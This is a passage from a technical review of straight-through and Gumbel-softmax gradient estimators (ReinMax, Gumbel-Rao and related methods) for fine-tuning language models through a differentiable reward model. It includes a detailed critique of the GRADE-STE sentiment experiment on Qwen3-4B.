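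Such noise can be drawn using the race described earlier. With rates θ_j = exp(z_j), the winning time is exponentially distributed with rate Σ_k θ_k, whichever token wins. Each losing token finishes later than the winner by an exponential time with its own rate θ_j. The negative logarithms of the finishing times are the noisy logits. The reward model runs only once, because its slope depends on the token, not the noise.

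The Rao–Blackwell theorem guarantees that conditioning keeps the gradient estimate's average the same and does not increase its variance. For the cubic reward at τ = 0.01, using 100 inner draws would cut the standard deviation from 2.03 to 0.20, but the average would still be −0.25, so the bias would not change.

The inner draws take extra memory and time. On a small optimisation problem with 128 binary choices, Liu and colleagues found that the straight-through Gumbel-softmax took 0.2 seconds per epoch and 5.5 MB, while using 100 inner draws took 0.8 seconds and 0.3 GB, and using 1,000 took 6.6 seconds and 3 GB. In a language model, storing 100 softmaxes over 32,000 tokens at 64 positions would take about 0.8 GB per response in 32-bit numbers. Keeping only the top 256 tokens, as Nel does, would reduce this to about 7 MB.

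*Cold Analysis of Rao-Blackwellized Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2023) shows that the estimator has a simple closed form as τ approaches 0, which makes the inner draws unnecessary. For two tokens, that form follows from the limit above. The gradient for B's logit is the slope at B times (1 − p)/2 if the model draws B, and the slope at A times p/2 if it draws A.

### ReinMax

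Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They prove that the ordinary straight-through estimator, which draws a token but uses the noise-free softmax at τ = 1, equals on average a first-order approximation of the gradient. This approximation replaces f(i) − f(j) with the slope of f at token j times the step from j to i. Their estimator, ReinMax, instead multiplies that step by the average of the slopes at both tokens.

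One draw supplies the slope at only one token, so ReinMax changes the softmax derivative to make both slopes appear in the average. If D is the drawn one-hot vector and J(q) = diag(q) − qqᵀ is the softmax derivative at the probabilities q, ReinMax multiplies the reward model's slope at D by

2J((p + D)/2) − ½J(p)

This takes a few extra lines of code and no extra pass through the reward model. Liu and colleagues measured the same time per epoch as with the straight-through estimator. With two tokens, the formula reduces to the factors (1 − p)/2 and p/2 above. *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) proves that ReinMax and the zero-temperature form of Gumbel-Rao are the same estimator in general.

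Averaging both slopes removes the bias completely when the reward is quadratic. Subtracting 3y_A y_B from the score in the three-token example makes the reward quadratic. The straight-through estimator averaged −0.02 for this reward, while the true gradient is 0.162. ReinMax gives −0.40 when the draw is A, 1.09 when it is B and 0.14 when it is C, which average exactly 0.162. More than half of the draws still give a gradient with the wrong sign, and the standard deviation rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

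A standard test problem used by Liu and colleagues shows how this can affect training. The task is to set each of 128 binary variables as close as possible to 0.45, so the best value for all of them is 0. With squared distance as the loss, the straight-through gradient for each variable is proportional to 2p − 0.9, where p is the probability of a 1. This gradient is zero at p = 0.45, so training settles there, although the true gradient would still move p towards 0. ReinMax does not have this false stationary point, and in the experiments it came close to the optimum for this loss and for two others with exponents of 1.5 and 3.

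ReinMax still fails on the cubic reward. The slopes at both ends are −1, so ReinMax returns −0.25, the same as the straight-through estimator. Liu and colleagues describe ReinMax as accurate to second order, a term from numerical methods meaning that the error shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller. The step from one token to another has a fixed length, so second-order accuracy doesn't guarantee a small error when the reward model bends sharply between them.

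Weighting the same slopes differently would not help. The reward −x also has a slope of −1 at both tokens, and for that reward −0.25 is the right answer. An estimator that uses only the slopes at single tokens gives the same result for both rewards, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

*Beyond ReinMax* considers adding the slope at the midpoint between two tokens, which gives Simpson's rule. This rule weights the three slopes by 1, 4 and 1 and divides by 6. It would be exact for the cubic reward, since (−1 + 8 − 1)/6 = 1. But it requires slopes at mixtures of token pairs, which the reward model has never been trained on, and a practical estimator would be complicated to build. Another option fits a curve to the end slopes and their rates of change, but this needs second derivatives of the reward model, which take too much computation. Equal weights on the two end slopes worked better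 than the unequal weights tested in the paper.

The actual reward values distinguish the two rewards, and a policy gradient uses these values directly. The REBAR estimator (Tucker et al., 2017) also starts from the policy gradient and uses the Gumbel-softmax only to cancel part of that gradient's noise. Curvature between tokens then makes the cancellation less effective but adds no bias. REBAR needs three reward evaluations per draw instead of one.

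### How the estimators perform in training

Most comparisons use networks that compress a handwritten digit into a few discrete choices and reconstruct it. The table shows training losses from *Beyond ReinMax* for three sizes of this task, where lower is better.

| Method | 4 choices, 8 options each | 12 choices, 16 options each | 8 choices, 64 options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 136.40 | 113.31 | 113.97 |
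| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 127.59 | 100.42 | 103.87 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 125.65 | 109.72 | 112.48 |
| ReinMax | 125.08 | 97.98 | 101.09 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 125.31 | 97.62 | 100.24 |
| ReinMax-CV | 124.94 | 98.21 | 100.66 |

ReinMax improves greatly on the plain straight-through estimator at every size, and Liu and colleagues found much the same in their own runs. Gumbel-Rao did much worse than the straight-through Gumbel-softmax with 64 options in both papers, even though in theory it can only improve on it. *Beyond ReinMax* notes that public implementations leave out part of the derivative, so their average differs slightly from the one in the theory. This may partly explain the poor results.

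Outside image reconstruction, the gains are smaller. On ListOps, where a network must work out the structure of nested arithmetic expressions, Liu and colleagues report a test accuracy of 68.07% for ReinMax, 67.30% for the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 66.26% for the plain straight-through estimator. Repeated runs of the first two had standard deviations of 1.18 and 2.50 points, so the order is uncertain. In a search for image-classifier designs, replacing the straight-through Gumbel-softmax with ReinMax raised test accuracy from 39.40% to 42.03% on a reduced version of ImageNet and from 93.23% to 93.44% on CIFAR-10.

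Liu and colleagues also compared ReinMax with RODEO, an unbiased policy-gradient method with strong variance reduction. With binary choices, and with RODEO evaluating the reward three times per step, ReinMax reached a training loss of 97.83 on handwritten digits against RODEO's 100.46, and 107.51 against 115.01 on characters from many alphabets. The unbiased methods did better on simpler problems with large batches, as one would expect, because a large batch averages away the noise of an unbiased method but not the bias of ReinMax.

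The recommended temperature differs by method. Among nine values tested between 0.1 and 5, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and Gumbel-Rao did best at τ of 1 or below, while the plain straight-through estimator and ReinMax did best at 1 or above. The derivations of the plain straight-through estimator and ReinMax hold at τ = 1, so a higher temperature only smooths their gradients, with some loss of accuracy.

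ReinMax's main drawback is its high variance. *Beyond ReinMax* reports a standard deviation of 7.40 for ReinMax on a partly trained network, compared with 2.73 for the straight-through estimator. The extra noise comes from the term that contains the drawn token. Replacing that token with the most probable one in this term reduced the standard deviation to 2.87, but added so much bias that training failed.

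The paper's two new estimators are less drastic. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which has less variance but a slightly different average. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy term, subtracts a straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate that fluctuates with it, and adds back a Gumbel-Rao estimate of what it subtracted. The subtraction and addition would cancel on average, except that the missing part of the derivative shifts the result slightly. Both estimators run about three times slower than ReinMax because they rely on inner draws.

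The better of the two improved the training loss by 0.1 to 0.9 points in the table. The paper suggests that variance matters more when each choice has many options, because ReinMax-Rao did best with 16 and 64 options. Gumbel-Rao's poor result at those sizes shows that low variance alone isn't enough.

The variance problem is likely to be worse with a real vocabulary. With two tokens, a linear reward and B at 1%, ReinMax returns 0.495 when it draws B and 0.005 when it draws A. The standard deviation is about 0.049, five times the true gradient of 0.0099, whereas the straight-through estimator is exact on every draw. To manage this trade-off, Hooper and Shekhovtsov take all estimators of this type that are exact for linear rewards and find the one with the least variance under a limit on the bias for quadratic rewards. They report that the resulting estimators match or beat every existing one.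 None of these studies tested a preference loss or a choice among thousands of tokens.

### Checking the gradient of a real model

Since the bias depends on how the reward varies between token embeddings, a developer has to measure it on the reward model in use. The test that needs the least compute covers one position in one response. The developer substitutes each of the 20 most probable tokens at that position, keeping everything else fixed, and records the reward. The developer then predicts each change in reward by multiplying the slope at the current token by the difference between the substitute's embedding and the current token's. This takes 20 forward passes and one backward pass.

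If the predictions have the right sign and roughly the right size, the straight-through gradient is usable at that position. If they don't, a backward pass for each candidate shows whether averaging the slopes at both tokens improves the prediction, in which case ReinMax should help. In the cubic example, both estimators predict −1 but the measured change is +1, so the test would rule out both. Testing a few dozen positions from different prompts is enough for a reasonable assessment.

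The more familiar check is to nudge the logits and take finite differences, as described earlier. The objective has to be the average reward over single tokens, because the finite difference of the greedy reward is zero, and that of the mixture's reward tests the code but not the bias. In the three-token example, raising B's logit by 0.1 gives an average reward of 0.452, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.420. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 0.16, the correct derivative.

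That calculation lists every token. Estimating the two averages from independent samples instead adds noise, which dividing by 0.2 magnifies. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient then takes about 22,000 draws for each average, while a policy gradient with a baseline needs about 41 draws for the same precision. A large policy-gradient sample is therefore the better reference for complete responses.

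Comparing the surrogate gradient with the policy gradient requires a fixed batch of prompts and frozen weights, with dropout, the KL penalty and gradient clipping switched off. Responses should be sampled from the model at temperature 1. One then averages the surrogate gradient over many draws and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the policy gradient. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Beyond ReinMax* used this measure with 1,024 estimates per checkpoint. The paper's smallest network had only 4,096 combinations of choices, so the paper could compare the estimates with the exact gradient.

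The exact gradient is not available for a language model, so the surrogate gradient is compared with a sampled policy gradient, whose noise lowers the similarity even if the surrogate is perfect. Splitting the policy-gradient sample into two halves corrects for this. If the halves have a similarity of c with each other, each has a similarity of about √c with the true gradient. For example, if c is 0.25 and the averaged surrogate gradient has a similarity of 0.4 with either half, its similarity with the true gradient is about 0.4/√0.25 = 0.8. If c is close to zero, the sample is too small to judge the surrogate.

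Cosine similarity ignores length, so the check should also compare the lengths of the two gradients. A higher learning rate can correct for a surrogate gradient that is uniformly too small, but if training includes a KL penalty, the penalty would have more influence relative to the reward than its weight β suggests.

The policy gradient can also be used occasionally to correct the surrogate gradient. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, do something similar for networks with low-precision weights. They combine the straight-through gradient, which is biased but takes little compute, with unbiased gradients estimated from loss values alone, which take much more.

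A good result before training may not hold for the whole run, because training changes which tokens are probable and moves the responses into regions where the reward model's curvature may differ. The check is therefore worth repeating at each saved checkpoint.

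## Carrying the gradient through a whole generated response

The examples so far mostly concern a single token. In a longer response, a token affects the reward directly, as input to the reward model, and indirectly, as input to the language model when it generates later tokens. A training method can send the gradient along both routes or only along the direct one.

### Predicting every position from a given text

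The simpler option starts from an existing complete response. In one parallel pass, the language model predicts each token from the response's preceding tokens. Each prediction becomes a surrogate token, and the reward model scores the resulting sequence. The gradient for each position passes through the reward model, one softmax and one pass of the language model, regardless of the response's length.

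The speech-synthesis method in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* appears to work this way. Its formula conditions each predicted speech token on the earlier tokens of a given sequence. Its training data pair ten thousand texts with speech synthesised by an existing model. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) restates the method with the same conditioning and a hard Gumbel-softmax.

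The drawback is that the predictions may not fit together. Suppose the stored text is "The cat purrs" and the model predicts "dog" after "The". At the third position, the model is given "The cat" and predicts "purrs", so the reward model receives "The dog purrs", which the model would be unlikely to generate on its own. This mismatch probably matters less in speech synthesis, where the text to be read aloud largely determines the tokens.

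*∇-Reasoner* (2026) starts from a given response and searches for a better one at inference time, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. It treats the logits at every position as free variables and adjusts them with straight-through gradients, so each token can change without the model first regenerating the earlier ones. The gradients still carry reward information from later tokens back to earlier ones through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to process its context.

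### What free generation adds

In free generation, the model takes its own surrogate tokens as input, so the gradient can also include a token's effect on later ones. A two-token response shows how well this works. Each token is A or B, both are equally likely at the first position, and the reward is 1 if the second token is B and 0 otherwise. The table gives the derivative of the reward with respect to B's logit at the first position, with τ = 1 and noise-free softmax derivatives. It assumes the second token's logits change linearly as the first token's weight moves from A to B.

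| Chance of B at the second position | True gradient | Given text | Straight-through | Soft argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% after A, 88% after B | 0.190 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| 0.7% after A, 99.3% after B | 0.247 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.625 |

Prediction from a given text misses the effect entirely. The straight-through estimator gets the sign right in both rows, but its gradient is far too small in the second row. There, the second token is nearly certain after a single A or B, so a slight change in the first token's weight barely affects it. The soft argmax feeds the model an even mixture of A and B, which leaves the second token uncertain, and it overestimates the effect.

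### The GRADE-STE training loop

Nel's GRADE-STE, in a preprint dated December 2025, uses free generation with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. For one prompt, the loop is:

```
prefix = embed(prompt)
kl = 0
for s in 1..64:
    z      = policy(prefix)
    z_ref  = reference(prefix)
    soft   = softmax((z + gumbel_noise) / tau)
    hard   = one_hot(argmax(soft))
    y[s]   = hard - stopgrad(soft) + soft
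    kl     = kl + KL(softmax(z), softmax(z_ref))
    prefix = append(prefix, y[s] @ E_policy)
reward = reward_model(prompt, y @ E_reward)
loss   = -reward + beta * kl
```

The prompt is the opening of a film review, at most 32 tokens long. At each step, the policy (the model in training) computes logits for the next token, and the reference model computes its own logits for the KL penalty. The next three lines draw a token with Gumbel noise and form the straight-through vector. The loop then adds that position's penalty to the total.

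The last line of the loop multiplies the vector by the policy's embedding matrix and appends the result to the prefix. This result equals an ordinary token's embedding, so the policy continues exactly as it would in ordinary generation. But the embedding stays connected in the computation graph to the logits that produced it, so the gradient passes from later tokens back to earlier ones.

After at most 64 generated tokens, the reward model receives the same vectors through its own embedding matrix. The loss is the negative reward plus 0.1 times the penalty. A preference loss would replace the negative reward with −log σ(reward − other), where "other" is the competing response's score. Nel averages the gradient over 16 responses, clips its norm at 1.0 and updates the policy with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The policy is Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. Training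 changes only small matrices added to its attention layers.

The reference model also has to take the differentiable prefix as input. If the code runs the reference model with gradients switched off, the penalty's gradient includes an earlier token's effect on the policy's later predictions but omits its effect on the reference model's later predictions.

The gradient through the loop is a poor guide to when the policy should end a response. The gradient at one position estimates the effect of changing that token while the others adjust slightly, but drawing the end-of-text token removes the rest of the response.

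### How the gradient grows or vanishes

Let a_t be the slope of the reward model with respect to the token weights y_t at position t. Adding the effect on later tokens gives the full slope:

g_t = a_t + Σ_{s>t} (∂z_s/∂y_t)ᵀ J_s g_s

Here z_s is the vector of logits at a later position s, and J_s is the softmax Jacobian there, which contains the factor 1/τ. When the model predicts from a given text, only a_t remains. Expanding g_s in the same way produces products of Jacobians, with one factor of 1/τ for each later surrogate token the gradient passes through.

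Recurrent networks, which pass information from each step only to the next, have a similar problem. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes their gradient as a chain of matrix products as long as the sequence. If each of 63 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.001 of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 405-fold. *Regularization and nonlinearities for neural language models* (2013) describes exponential decay of the gradient in recurrent language models.

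A transformer attends directly to all earlier tokens, so the gradient from token 64 can reach token 1 in one hop. It can also pass through any subset of the 62 tokens in between, giving 2⁶² possible paths. If each hop multiplies the gradient by a, the sum over all paths is a(1 + a)⁶². For a = 0.1 this is about 37, so the gradient can grow overall even though each hop shrinks it tenfold. Real growth should be slower, because paths with opposite signs partly cancel and attention divides its weight among the earlier tokens.

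By Nair's bound, each softmax at temperature τ multiplies the gradient's length by at most 1/(2τ), which is 0.25 at τ = 2 and 5 at τ = 0.1. On a path through ten near-tied tokens at τ = 0.1, the softmax factors alone could multiply the gradient by nearly ten million. A single token with probability near 1 on the path would reduce that product to almost zero. At low temperatures, most responses therefore give small gradients and a few give very large ones.

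However, low temperature can't explain the instability in Nel's experiments. The version of GRADE that passes mixtures forward had gradient norms that occasionally exceeded 200, while the straight-through version stayed stable. Since τ never fell below about 1.8, each softmax multiplied the gradient by at most 0.28, so the growth must have come from the networks' derivatives at the mixtures.

### Clipping, truncating and detaching

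Clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls it an "inelegant but ubiquitous solution" and recommends it over a lower learning rate, which would shrink every step to guard against a few bad ones. Clipping the batch's average gradient shrinks every response's contribution by the same factor, so an outlier still dominates. Suppose one of 16 responses has a gradient norm of 200 and the others have norms of 1. The average then has a norm of about 12.5, and after clipping to 1.0 the step still points almost entirely in the outlier's direction. Clipping each response separately avoids this, but it takes extra code and gives every response whose gradient exceeds the threshold the same influence.

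Truncation cuts the gradient after a fixed number of steps. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a model that generates DNA sequences by filling in masked positions over 128 steps. The gradient passes back through only the last steps, using Gumbel-softmax mixtures. The activity score is a model's prediction of how strongly a sequence drives gene expression. A separate classifier predicts whether the DNA is accessible in the cell. The last column shows similarity to highly active natural sequences.

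| Steps the gradient passes through | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Correlation with natural sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.569 |
| 50 | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 |
| 75 | 4.61 | 52.8% | 0.238 |

Wang and colleagues prefer to carry the gradient through 50 diffusion steps. They argue that a shorter path can't train the early stages of generation, while a longer one uses more memory and is harder to optimise. The results for 75 steps fit this explanation, but the shortest path had the highest activity, though with less natural output. A language model that writes from left to right may need a different cut-off, because each diffusion step can revise many positions at once.

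In the GRADE-STE loop, one can truncate the gradient by applying stopgrad to each embedding before appending it to the prefix. Detaching only the early tokens removes their influence on later tokens from the gradient, but each early token still receives its direct gradient from the reward model. Detaching every token removes all paths between positions. The code can then generate the response with ordinary fast inference, save the Gumbel noise, and rerun the policy over the finished response in one parallel pass. The saved noise reproduces the same tokens, so the reward model scores a coherent text, unlike "The dog purrs". The drawback is the zero in the two-token example, where the method gives the first token no credit for its effect on the second.

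A learned critic can restore some of that credit. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) train a model that refines embeddings for a whole response over several steps and converts them into tokens only at the end. They train a critic to predict from an intermediate state whether the final answer will pass a program's check. Each policy update runs the model without gradients up to a given step, then backpropagates the critic's prediction through that step alone. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps, and the checking program need not be differentiable.

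On four reasoning tasks, this raised accuracy by 4.7 to 14.2 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning, while a policy gradient changed it by −0.2 to +3.9. A version whose critic averaged the token representations before predicting a single value gained 0.1 to 8.3 points, less than the full method on every task. Because the policy changes during training, Han and colleagues keep refitting the critic's final layers and add extra steps when its predictions get worse. A similar critic could score each prefix in a left-to-right model, but their model needs no surrogate at intermediate steps because its embeddings there are continuous.

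### Memory for the vocabulary and the network

Keeping only the 256 highest logits, as Nel does, reduces the memory for one set of token weights 125-fold (in 32-bit numbers):

| | 64 tokens, 1 response | 1,000 tokens, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,000 tokens | 8.2 MB | 2.0 GB |
| Top 256 tokens | 0.07 MB | 16 MB |

Training may store several arrays of this size, including the logits, the noise and the straight-through vectors. The shortened version also has to store which tokens it kept. Nel's figure of 32,000 is too low for Qwen3-4B, whose vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so the full arrays are almost five times as large as in the table.

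The KL penalty can undo the memory saving because it compares the full distributions. Nel computes the penalty one position at a time and accumulates the result, but automatic differentiation normally keeps the full softmax from every position for the backward pass. To preserve the saving, the code has to either recompute those values or restrict the penalty to the retained tokens too, which would make the penalty approximate.

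For a short response, the network's internal values take far more memory than the token weights. By a common rule of thumb, a model with Qwen3-4B's 36 layers and width of 2,560 stores about 3 MB per token for the backward pass. With a 32-token prompt and a cache that retains earlier results, the policy processes 95 tokens and stores about 0.3 GB. Without a cache, it reprocesses the whole prefix at every step, for a total of 4,064 tokens and about 13 GB. Nel mentions a cache only for the reference model. A cache for the policy is harder to build because it has to preserve the gradient links between steps.

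Checkpointing reduces this memory by discarding most internal values and recomputing them during the backward pass. Storing only the input to each layer would cut the 13 GB to about 0.7 GB. Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, or about a third more computation if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. If the recomputed part includes the sampling step, the code has to reuse the original Gumbel noise, because fresh noise could produce a different token and a gradient for the wrong response.

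### When the reward model has a different vocabulary

Multiplying y by the reward model's embedding matrix raises an error if the two models' vocabularies differ in size. If the vocabularies have the same size but a different order, the code runs, but the reward model receives embeddings for the wrong tokens. Comparing the score from y with the score of the same text tokenized normally reveals this mismatch.

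Building the reward model from the generator avoids the mismatch. Nel froze a copy of Qwen3-4B and used 5,000 labelled reviews to train a small classifier on top of it, which reached over 90% accuracy on held-out reviews. This is easy for film-review sentiment, but a team with a good reward model from another model family would have to give it up or retrain it.

Replacing the reward model's input layer keeps more of the original network. *Differentiable Reward Optimization* replaced the part of a speech recogniser that processes audio with an embedding layer for the generator's speech tokens. It then retrained the recogniser on more than 13,000 hours of recordings labelled by existing models. The word error rate rose from 8.67% to 11.3% in English and from 7.59% to 7.70% in Chinese. The paper attributes the increase to information that the speech tokens don't carry.

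For text, one could also train a new reward model that shares the generator's vocabulary and imitates the old model's scores. This carries the same risk of imitation errors as using a reward model in place of a human judge. A fixed table that maps each token to its counterpart works only where both vocabularies contain the same pieces. If one has "unhappy" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "happy", the replacement takes two positions and shifts the rest of the response. Policy gradients and online DPO avoid this problem because they pass ordinary text to the reward model.

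### How language models read soft embeddings

Methods that pass mixtures forward depend on how the generator and the reward model respond to inputs that neither saw in training. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, note that a soft embedding always lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of their weighted averages. This prevents extreme inputs, but the mixtures can still be unfamiliar to both models.

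*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* tested the response directly in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The models wrote their intermediate reasoning as either ordinary tokens or soft embeddings, then answered in ordinary text. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Sampled tokens | Greedy tokens | Soft embeddings | Soft embeddings with Gumbel noise |
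|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Soft embeddings did worse than sampled tokens in all three models. To find out why, the study collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. At each step, it compared the model's next prediction after the soft embedding with its predictions after the most probable token alone and after the second most probable alone. The prediction after the soft embedding was almost always nearly identical to the one after the top token, and often almost completely different from the one after the second.

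This comparison alone doesn't prove the model ignores the second token, because the top token has most of the weight at many steps. A further test fixed the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, at points where the two tokens led to different continuations. The study translated each layer's internal state into its most likely tokens and compared them with the states each token produced alone. Both continuations became more likely in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the continuation from the 0.6 token became dominant and the other became less likely.

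The result suggests that the network itself makes a near-discrete choice between the tokens. If the token with the larger weight determines the continuation, almost all of the switch happens as the second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The average slope in that range is about five times that of a straight line between the two tokens, and the slope elsewhere is close to zero. A gradient at a mixture would then be too large near equal weights and too small elsewhere, even at a high temperature.

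This could explain the difference between Nel's two versions. At τ near 2, mixtures often contain several tokens with similar weights. The slope may be steep there, and steep slopes multiply over successive steps. The straight-through version evaluates the network only at single tokens, where the slope may be close to zero. Its gradients would then be stable partly because they miss much of the effect of switching tokens. Nel's experiments don't test this explanation. The reward model could behave the same way, since its transformer is a frozen language model with a new classifier on top.

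Adding Gumbel noise improved soft embeddings enough to beat sampled tokens by 0.4 to 1.1 points. At the chosen temperature of 0.5, the noise often gives one randomly drawn token most of the weight, so the model's input is again close to an ordinary sample. These gains therefore don't show that the model can follow two continuations at once.

Training on soft embeddings may help, and it doesn't require backpropagating through the whole chain. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each soft embedding h and treats the result, h̃, as a sampled action. The action's log-probability is −‖h̃ − h‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. A policy gradient can use this formula with any reward, and the main extra storage is one probability vector per step.

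Zheng and colleagues object that a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so noise in the embedding doesn't reveal which token's probability should change. They instead add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and apply the policy gradient there. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on a single attempt was only 0.13 percentage points higher than with the same kind of training on ordinary tokens. The share of problems that the models solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 2.19 points.

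## How the method compares with policy gradients on text

GRADE, the sentiment experiment by Nel, appears to be the only published test on text that trains the same language model with both a softened argmax and policy gradients. The straight-through version performed best by a wide margin, but the experiment is small, and its design makes it hard to tell how much of the margin comes from the gradient estimator.

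### GRADE's results

The task is to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. Each prompt is the first one or two sentences of a review, up to 200 characters. Nel divided the reviews into four non-overlapping sets: 5,000 to train the reward model, 10,000 to train the policies, 2,000 for validation and 25,000 for the final test. Every method fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. Training lasted 250 steps of 16 responses, 4,000 in all, with at most 64 new tokens per response.

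Nel compared the two versions of GRADE with two policy-gradient methods. The first, REINFORCE, is the basic policy gradient described earlier, with a running average of past rewards as its baseline. The second, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes several updates on each batch of responses (four here) and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% per batch. It also trains a network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline.

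| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Reported gradient spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE (single tokens forward) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 |
| GRADE (mixtures forward) | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | Not reported |

GRADE-STE's test reward is 50% higher than PPO's and 24% higher than REINFORCE's. The rewards of individual responses had standard deviations between 0.31 and 0.39, so with 25,000 test responses the standard error of each average is about 0.002. The differences are too large to be explained by which reviews were chosen for the test. They might still be due to randomness in training, since Nel reports one result per method and no repeat runs with other random seeds. The code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication.

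The significance tests don't fill this gap. Nel applied t-tests to the rewards from the last 20% of training steps, about 50 values per method, and found GRADE-STE ahead of every other method with p < 0.001. Successive rewards from one run share the same model, so the tests can show that two runs differed but not that two methods do. In the same tests, the mixture version of GRADE was significantly worse than PPO, although it beat PPO by 0.08 on the test set. There was no significant difference between PPO and REINFORCE, although they were 0.107 apart on the test set.

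### Reward and drift

Nel evaluated the policies with the same classifier that served as the reward model in training. Testing on new prompts shows whether a policy's behaviour carries over to other reviews, but not whether the policy has overfit to this classifier. Nel reports no score from a second classifier, no human ratings and no measure of fluency.

The methods also moved different distances from the reference model. GRADE-STE had the highest KL, at about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. Nel interprets the large KL as a sign that a stable gradient made substantial updates possible. But a policy can usually gain reward by drifting further, at least at first, so final rewards reflect both gradient quality and distance from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL for each method would separate the two.

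The drift is large for the reward gained. Picking the best of n responses from an untrained model gives a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of four. If the reported KL of 11 is the total over a response, it corresponds to picking the best of about 160,000. The best of four from the untrained model would have been a useful baseline, and it requires no training.

Nel doesn't report the untrained model's score either, but REINFORCE's result gives some indication of it. The average of a reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.01 allows a change of at most 0.07. If REINFORCE's KL was that small, the untrained model scored at least 0.55 and PPO made it worse. This is only suggestive, because a KL of 0.1, which allows a change of 0.22, would also look like zero on a graph that extends to 12. Still, PPO's low score may be due more to its settings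 than to policy gradients in general.

The KL figures are also hard to reconcile with the training objective, which is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL. GRADE-STE's KL of 11 gives a penalty of 1.1 and an objective of about −0.34. If the reward is the classifier's probability of a positive review, as the values suggest, the untrained model's objective can't be below zero, because its penalty is zero. By this measure, training made the model worse, yet Nel reports that the loss fell throughout the run. Most likely, the graph and the loss use different scales for KL, for example a total over the response in the graph and an average per token in the loss. The penalty would then have been about 64 times weaker than it appears, which would help explain the drift.

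### What the gradient measurements show

Nel attributes GRADE-STE's success mainly to a gradient spread more than 14 times lower than REINFORCE's. Nel calls this quantity a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another, and doesn't explain how it was computed. If the figures are variances, the standard deviations differ by a factor of only about four.

A low spread also can't be interpreted without the size of the gradient. Multiplying every reward by 0.07 would reduce REINFORCE's spread 14-fold without making its gradient more accurate. Training would hardly change apart from the effect of the KL penalty, because the AdamW optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. As the previous section explained, the straight-through gradient may be small because the networks respond weakly to slight changes around a single token. Comparing the methods fairly requires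 the ratio of the spread to the average gradient, which Nel doesn't give.

GRADE-STE's larger drift is indirect evidence that this ratio was better, because with AdamW a gradient with a consistent direction moves the model further than one that keeps changing direction. But all four methods used the same learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and Nel doesn't describe tuning it for each method. A higher rate might have moved REINFORCE just as far.

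In the version that passes mixtures forward, the Gumbel-softmax gradient had a reported spread more than 1,300 times REINFORCE's. This contradicts Nel's claim that the gradient never varies more than the policy gradient, even though the proof sketch covers this version. The sketch relies on the reward being smooth, but a smooth function can still be very steep. Nel blames the instability on a mismatch between soft and hard tokens.

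Another measurement fits poorly with the claim of stable training. The variance of the training reward within windows of 50 steps was 0.055 for GRADE-STE, 0.030 for PPO and 0.026 for REINFORCE. Nel attributes GRADE-STE's higher variance to its continued improvement. A steady rise of size d within a window adds d²/12 to the variance, so the reward would have to rise by about 0.6 every 50 steps to explain the gap between GRADE-STE and REINFORCE, but it reached only about 0.75 over the whole run.

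Nel also argues that soft tokens act as regularisation, because GRADE-STE scored higher on the test set than on validation. A simpler explanation is that GRADE-STE was still improving when validation ended. Validation ran every 100 steps, so the last one was at step 200, while the test came after step 250. The mixture version's reward was about 0.35 in training and 0.590 in the test, but this difference doesn't measure generalisation, because the model trained on mixtures and produced ordinary tokens in the test.

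The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of temperature, because the run covered only the first 250 steps of a 2,000-step schedule. Reward rose as τ fell, but both changed with the number of training steps.

The policy gradient methods ran faster than GRADE. On one A100 GPU, each GRADE run took about two hours, PPO an hour and a half, and REINFORCE one hour. REINFORCE could therefore have trained on twice as many responses in the time GRADE-STE took. It could also have used a stronger baseline. Nel discusses but doesn't test group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average.

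### A dialogue study from 2023

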